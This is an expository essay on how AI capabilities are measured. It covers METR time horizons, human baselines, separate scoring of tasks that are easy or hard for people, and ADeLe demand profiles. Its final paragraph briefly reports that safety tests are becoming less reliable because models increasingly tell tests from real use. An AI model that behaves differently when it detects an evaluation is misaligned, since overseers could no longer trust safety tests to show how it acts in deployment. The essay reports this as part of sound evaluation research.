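Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, so length was not the only thing that made tasks hard for it. One would expect this pattern if some tasks cause far more errors per minute than others. The model is likely to fail more than one in four of the one-hour tasks, so its horizon of almost five hours does not mean it will reliably complete shorter tasks.

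### How well human time predicts AI success

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public results on 228 software tasks, using the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR does. It found that human time tracks how hard tasks are for AI with a good signal-to-noise ratio overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, doubling the human time does not correspond to the same increase in difficulty for AI as it does elsewhere on the scale.

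The good overall result applies to software tasks that a computer can mark automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best in this kind of domain. It also gives cases where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI systems fail at some simple problems of spatial reasoning or everyday physics that people solve very quickly. They also quickly complete some tasks that take people extremely long, as a calculator does with long multiplication.

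The horizon also depends on the speed of the people who were timed. If METR had hired engineers who were half as fast on every task, every horizon would be twice as long, even with the same AIs. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would grow by the same factor. The trend in horizons is therefore safer to use than a claim that a model can do "five hours of work".

The choice of tasks also affects a model's measured time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The increase came entirely from the change to the test, though it is small compared with the growth in time horizons over several years.

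METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. METR has too few tasks this long, and testers need plenty both above and below the length at which a model succeeds half the time to locate that point. The curve's gentle slope makes the problem worse. With Opus 4.5's slope (β), a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length has twice the horizon of one that succeeds on 50%. With only 20 tasks near that length, chance alone could easily produce that 10-point difference.

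*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents and the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving such readings out when fitting a trend. It then extends the trend line to tasks that take a person a working week, month or year. It estimates the uncertainty by resampling the models 10,000 times. The paper acknowledges that this covers variation between models but not uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks. The uncertainty bands around the forecast are therefore probably too narrow, even if the trend continues.

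### Choosing people for a baseline

Any claim that AI has caught up with people depends on how human performance was measured. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues argue that human baselines must be more rigorous and better documented before such comparisons can be made with confidence. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and provide another point of reference.

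ARC Prize has published most of this information for ARC-AGI-3. It paid participants $115 or about $130 (accounts differ) for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants attempted about nine games per session, or one every ten minutes, although the developers allowed for games that take up to 20 minutes. Those who got stuck lost little by moving on. With more time or a larger bonus, people might have finished more than 42% of the public games.

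Tools can also make a comparison between AI and humans unfair. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to model the movements of patrols. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools and does not compare it with the human scores.

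About ten players per game is enough to show that some people can finish it, but gives only a rough idea of how many. If five of ten players finish, the true share in the population they come from could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The result also depends on who the players are. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, points out that ARC's testers were not a representative sample. It mentions an independent study of 1,729 online workers that gives two human baselines for the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The workers averaged 64%, but 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten workers who tried them.

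Whether an AI matches human performance can depend on which human score it is compared with. The average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post on o3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% in October 2026, which is about level with the average person but almost 40 percentage points below the panel that solved every task.

Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 is just as ambiguous, because its meaning depends on which human Astra is compared with. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored higher, 62.7% with the Standard harness, but on a different set of games. A score of 100% represents a player who completes every level in the median number of actions among people who completed it. Few if any real participants did that, because people who got stuck on a level do not count towards its median.

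METR's times raise the same issue because they measure only successful attempts. If some engineers complete a task in an hour but most fail, the task is harder than its one-hour rating suggests.

A panel of experts can score far higher than any of its members would alone. An exam might have equal numbers of questions from 100 fields, with specialists getting 90% right in their own field and 5% in the others. A panel with one specialist answering the questions in each field would score 90%, but any one of them taking the whole exam would score about 6%. A model that scored 48% would do far worse than the panel but about eight times as well as any single member. A university choosing between the model and a physicist to answer physics questions would need the model's score on the physics questions alone.

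## Whether progress should be scored separately for the two kinds of task

Testers can split an exam by human difficulty as well as by subject. Before any AI system takes the exam, they would measure how often a stated group of people succeeds at each task under stated conditions. They might call a task easy for people if at least 90% of the group succeed, hard if at most 30% do, and intermediate otherwise. They would then publish the AI system's score for each category as well as its total score.

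The proposal also changes how testers should interpret a failure. If the system fails a task that is easy for people, testers look for an auxiliary factor. If they find none, the failure is evidence of a weakness people don't share. If the system fails a task that is hard for people, nobody should rely on it for that task, but the failure is only weak evidence that it lacks an ability people have.

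In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend that tests include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, alongside tasks at the limits of human ability. They do not ask for separate scores on the two kinds of task.

### Two systems with the same total

Suppose two AI systems take a test with 50 tasks of each kind.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people | Total |
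|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| System B | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60 of 100 |

Systems A and B each fail 40 tasks. Most people would also fail 35 of the tasks A fails, so A mainly lacks what most people lack. Nearly anyone could do 25 of the tasks B fails, so B either lacks something people have or faces an obstacle they don't.

The tie also depends on the test having equal numbers of the two kinds. If a share e of the work is easy for people and the rest is hard, the expected success rates are

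A: 0.9 × e + 0.3 × (1 − e)

B: 0.5 × e + 0.7 × (1 − e)

When four in five tasks are easy for people, A succeeds at 78% of all the tasks and B at 54%. When only one in five is easy, A succeeds at 42% and B at 66%. An office with mostly routine work should therefore choose A, while a laboratory with hard problems and a way to check the answers should choose B.

Splitting the test makes each score less precise. Chance can easily move a score of 50% by 14 percentage points in either direction on 50 tasks, compared with 10 points on 100 tasks. The 40-point gaps between A and B are too large to be due to chance, but testers would need hundreds of tasks of each kind to confirm a gap of five points.

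### What separate scores would show

Infobae's *Los tres “chiflados” de la IA, ¿quién tiene la razón?* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report credits leading systems with gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but adds that they still fail some seemingly simple tasks. In a combined score, the Olympiad results could mask those failures. With separate scores, developers would see that the weakness is peculiar to machines and could look for causes that don't affect people, such as the way models receive text.

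Separate scores also make it harder to hold a machine to a standard that people don't meet. A 2026 comment in *Nature* argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, the comment replies to ten common objections by arguing that in each case critics demand either something general intelligence doesn't require or something people can't do. Some critics, for example, demand a discovery like Einstein's theory of relativity.

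The same principle counts against inflated claims for machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment's remark that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations". On a test of 50 everyday tasks and 50 long multiplications, a calculator with enough digits would score 0 on the everyday tasks and 50 on the multiplications, the same total as a system that solved half of each. Establishing that a model has general intelligence therefore requires showing that it can do the ordinary things nearly everyone can do, as well as answering unfair objections.

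Separate scores also help users, who may assume that a system that solves a hard problem can also solve an easy one. Someone who has watched B solve a problem that most people can't might not check its work on a simple task, although B fails half of the simple tasks. The user baffled by a model that could add 50-digit numbers but not 3913 + 92 had made this assumption.

Such a warning matters more if these errors are still common. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes models that advise walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned, but says such mistakes are getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a test of similar trick questions, models came close to the average human score in about a year and a half. The essay adds that some of the questions also fool people. It also suggests, without giving measurements, that a system would usually catch such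 a mistake during a longer job.

As these errors become rarer, testers need more easy tasks to detect them. A system that fails 1% of the tasks people find easy has about a 60% chance of passing all 50 in the example. Given 1,000 such tasks, it would fail about ten. Dropping easy tasks from a test because the best systems seem to have mastered them would therefore be a mistake.

### Objections to separate scores

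One objection to separate scoring is that a tool's usefulness doesn't depend on what people find hard. Nobody chooses a spreadsheet because its sums are hard for humans, and Marcus's argument that machines should exceed people also supports the objection. The objection holds when a system works alone on a known mix of tasks, because then only its success rate on that mix matters.

Human difficulty matters when people share the work with AI. Suppose people solve 47 of the 50 easy tasks in the example and 10 of the 50 hard ones. If they keep the easy tasks and give the hard ones to the machine, the team solves 62 tasks with A and 82 with B. A and B solve the same number of tasks on their own, but B is much more useful to the team, provided that people can tell in advance which tasks to keep.

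Another difficulty is that most real tasks mix both kinds. A lawyer writing a brief needs rare knowledge but also has to copy names and dates correctly. Suppose a job has one step that is hard for people and nine that are easy, and that every step must succeed. With the success rates from the example, the chances of finishing it are

A: 0.3 × 0.9^9 ≈ 12%

B: 0.7 × 0.5^9 ≈ 0.1%

B is more than twice as good at the hard step but almost never finishes the job. So separate scores are still informative about mixed tasks, and the score on easy tasks can matter more than the one on hard tasks. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody corrects mistakes. If systems catch their own mistakes, as Epoch AI expects, both would do better.

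Mixed tasks do make classification harder. If people get each of twelve sums right 90% of the time, only 28% will get all twelve right. A tester who marks the twelve sums as one task would class it as hard for people, although every part is easy. Testers can avoid this by measuring people on the parts as well as on the whole. A human baseline for image generation would likewise separate describing, arranging and painting.

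Which tasks count as easy for people also depends on who takes the test. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would rather compare AI with the world's population. They object that many baselines come from small groups that were easy to recruit, often in rich Western countries. If 92% of adults with an upper secondary education can do a task but only 60% of all adults can, the task would count as easy on the first baseline and as medium difficulty on the second.

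Nobody can give every benchmark to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would score. The model received a question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and predicted the rate for a different population. The researchers checked the method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science.

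An error of 12 points is enough to move a task from one class to another. On TIMSS, the models' predictions also correlated with the full sample's results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on that test. Estimates for the whole world are even harder to trust, because there are no worldwide results to check them against. For now, it is safer to name the group tested and publish its success rate on every task, so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

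Calling tasks "hard for AI" can be circular if it means only that no system has solved them yet. Humanity's Last Exam left out questions that AI could already answer, which guaranteed low early scores, such as the 2.7% for GPT-4o reported in the University of Sydney article.

This kind of selection can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the roughly 800 it gets wrong. If the same model tries those 800 again, it will get about 160 right.

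Separate scoring avoids circularity by sorting tasks by people's results. The list of tasks that are hard only for AI is then a finding about particular systems at a particular date. Testers who want to track those tasks over time should fix the list on a stated date and keep using it after systems begin to solve them.

Companies could also use separate scores to excuse poor results. B's developer could advertise its 70% on hard tasks and dismiss the easy ones as trick questions, while A's developer could advertise its 90% on easy tasks and say that people fail the hard ones too. Testers can prevent much of this by setting the classes before the test and always publishing both scores with the total. They also need to make clear that the rule for interpreting failures is for judging a system's abilities, not for deciding whether its wrong answers are acceptable in a setting such as a pharmacy.

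### Single scores and human baselines

The usual alternative is a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of a single score with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average helps little in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

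More elaborate single scores share this weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to the results of many models on many benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, objects that the index's scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, and that one dimension cannot explain why a model fails. The team also considers METR's time horizon too simple because it describes tasks only by their length. The team is promoting a rival method, but A and B show that it is right about the limits of one dimension. A single score is still convenient for following a trend over several years.

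Scoring AI relative to people gives the score a clearer meaning. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and a large human sample the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. Ten results are more informative than one, but they don't separate tasks by human difficulty. If all 100 tasks in the example tested reasoning and counted equally, A and B would outperform the same percentage of people.

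The percentage also stops rising once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. The word "superhuman", which commentators often use for such a system, is a poor measure of progress. Romero and colleagues point out that whether AI looks superhuman depends on the benchmark and the people chosen for comparison. They cite models that scored 85–88% on graduate-level science questions, where experts in the field averaged about 70%, and web-search agents that reached only 50–70% of human performance. Both results were correct, but neither shows whether AI in general had surpassed people.

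They would replace the word with a scale based on how rare success is:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at the task, and B is the factor by which that share falls with each extra level. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 can do a task at level 3. When Romero and colleagues used this scale to check existing ratings of how demanding questions are, they found that B was about 32 for the length of a task and about 5 for knowledge. A rise of three levels therefore makes success about 33,000 times rarer for length and about 130 times rarer for knowledge, so the same number of levels above the average person can mean very different things.

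These estimates are uncertain because they rest on language models' guesses about the world population and on only a few very hard questions. For social cognition, the estimated difficulty fell as the rated level rose, probably because there were too few examples. Still, the results show that levels on different scales need calibration before they can be compared.

Others object to making human ability the target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) asks whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If people are specialists too, a system could match them at everything they do and still not be general. The *Nature* comment keeps the concept of general intelligence but argues that it doesn't require superhuman ability, since no person outperforms the best experts in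 almost every field.

### Profiles of what tasks demand

Zhou and colleagues describe a task by the abilities it requires instead of by the share of people who fail it. Their method, ADeLe, appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of a question from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

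For example, a question may be where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of them, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.94 depending on the rubric.

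To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions for which no other demand has a higher rating. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the researchers added many more level 5 questions, its accuracy could fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

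Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can then predict and explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands much more of the second ability than the model has.

To make more precise predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They compared these models' predictions with those from a fine-tuned language model and from lists of numbers called word embeddings. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a question the language model gets right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5.

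| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where a user most needs a prediction. Even there, when comparing a random success with a random failure, they rank the failure as more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time. That is good enough to help decide which answers to check first, but not which ones need no checking. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the share of pairs ranked correctly on new benchmarks was only 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

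A summary on the website of Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the method, makes the results sound better than the preprint does. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

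Profiles describe mixed tasks better than two classes can, because every question has a rating for each demand. They also show when a benchmark tests something other than what its label suggests. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one, so two researchers using different tests could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

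However, profiles may miss the errors that separate scoring is best at finding. Counting the letters in a word demands little of any ability on the list, so a strong model's profile would predict success, even if the model fails because it receives the word as a single token. Testers could look for low-demand questions that the model unexpectedly gets wrong. Testing people on the same questions would confirm that the questions are easy for humans, which the ratings alone cannot do.

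The first version of ADeLe covers only text, not navigation, pictures or robotics. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since, so the scales need harder questions. Other researchers have reused the ratings, for example to choose smaller sets of test questions in *Scales++* (2025).

### Judging systems by their role

In August 2026, a group that included José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on ADeLe, published an article in *Science* proposing a broader change. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a University of Cambridge research centre, says the article rejects the idea that AI progress is a single ladder leading to human-level and then "superhuman" intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalled that in 2000 he had asked for "non-anthropomorphic" tests that give more than a yes-or-no answer.

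The article recommends judging a system from three standpoints. Diversity concerns whether its strengths, weaknesses and behaviour suit a particular role. Partnership concerns whether working with it helps people think and create, or makes them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns whether its use benefits society as a whole, not just the user. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* adds that the researchers want to simulate scenarios to anticipate a system's benefits and harms before it is deployed.

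Under this approach, choosing between A and B would start with the job. A would suit a role made up of everyday requests, and B might suit a research group that checks every answer. But B could be a bad choice even for that group if junior researchers stopped practising the skills they need to check its work, which could not be seen from any score on the original 100 tasks.

Role-based testing also has drawbacks. Testers need a new evaluation for every role, and results for a legal assistant and a laboratory assistant have no common unit. Effects on skills may take years to appear, by which time the company has probably replaced the model. These problems make role-based testing hard to use for tracking progress across AI as a whole. Human difficulty would also still matter in these tests, because the best partner for people depends partly on which tasks they already do well.

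### Which scheme suits which purpose

For forecasting, a single score on a fixed set of tasks is often enough, because measuring a trend requires a number that is comparable from year to year. Separate scores are useful for checking which kind of task the gains came from. If B rose from 60 to 70 by solving ten more hard tasks, it would still fail half of the easy ones, and a forecast that it will soon replace people in routine work would be too optimistic.

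Human difficulty is not much help in sorting the hardest tasks. Epoch AI has begun testing models on mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. All of these are hard for people, so splitting them by human success would leave one class empty. Forecasters can instead count how many problems AI solves and study each solution. For tasks such as making a program run faster, they can keep measuring improvements after AI passes the best human result.

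A company deciding whether to deploy a system should test it on the work it will do, with the tools it will have. Burnell and colleagues insist that tests of general abilities cannot replace this testing, although such tests can help explain failures. A demand profile can help the company choose which systems to try and which answers to check. If people and the system will divide the work, the company also needs separate scores for the two kinds of task, measured with its own employees as the human group.

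Separate scores matter most for claims about general intelligence. Even a calculator succeeds at tasks that few people can do, so a persuasive case would also show near-human success at a wide range of tasks that most people can do. One way to check the range is to use Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. A high score on one test doesn't show this range, because AI abilities are not bundled together as they are in people, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes.

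The score that matters for safety depends on the danger being tested. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers should focus on tasks that are hard for that person and give the model the best tools and instructions available. A model that fails at everyday tasks could still provide such help. Infobae reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would significantly help beginners trying to develop biological weapons. Beginners are the right human group for that test, rather than experts or average adults.

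An AI system's errors can be more dangerous on tasks its human supervisors find easy, because the supervisors may not think to check them. They can use a separate score for easy tasks to judge how often to expect such errors. Neither score measures what a system will choose to do when it is able to cause harm, so Burnell and colleagues call for separate tests of such tendencies. According to Infobae's summary of the safety report, those tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use.
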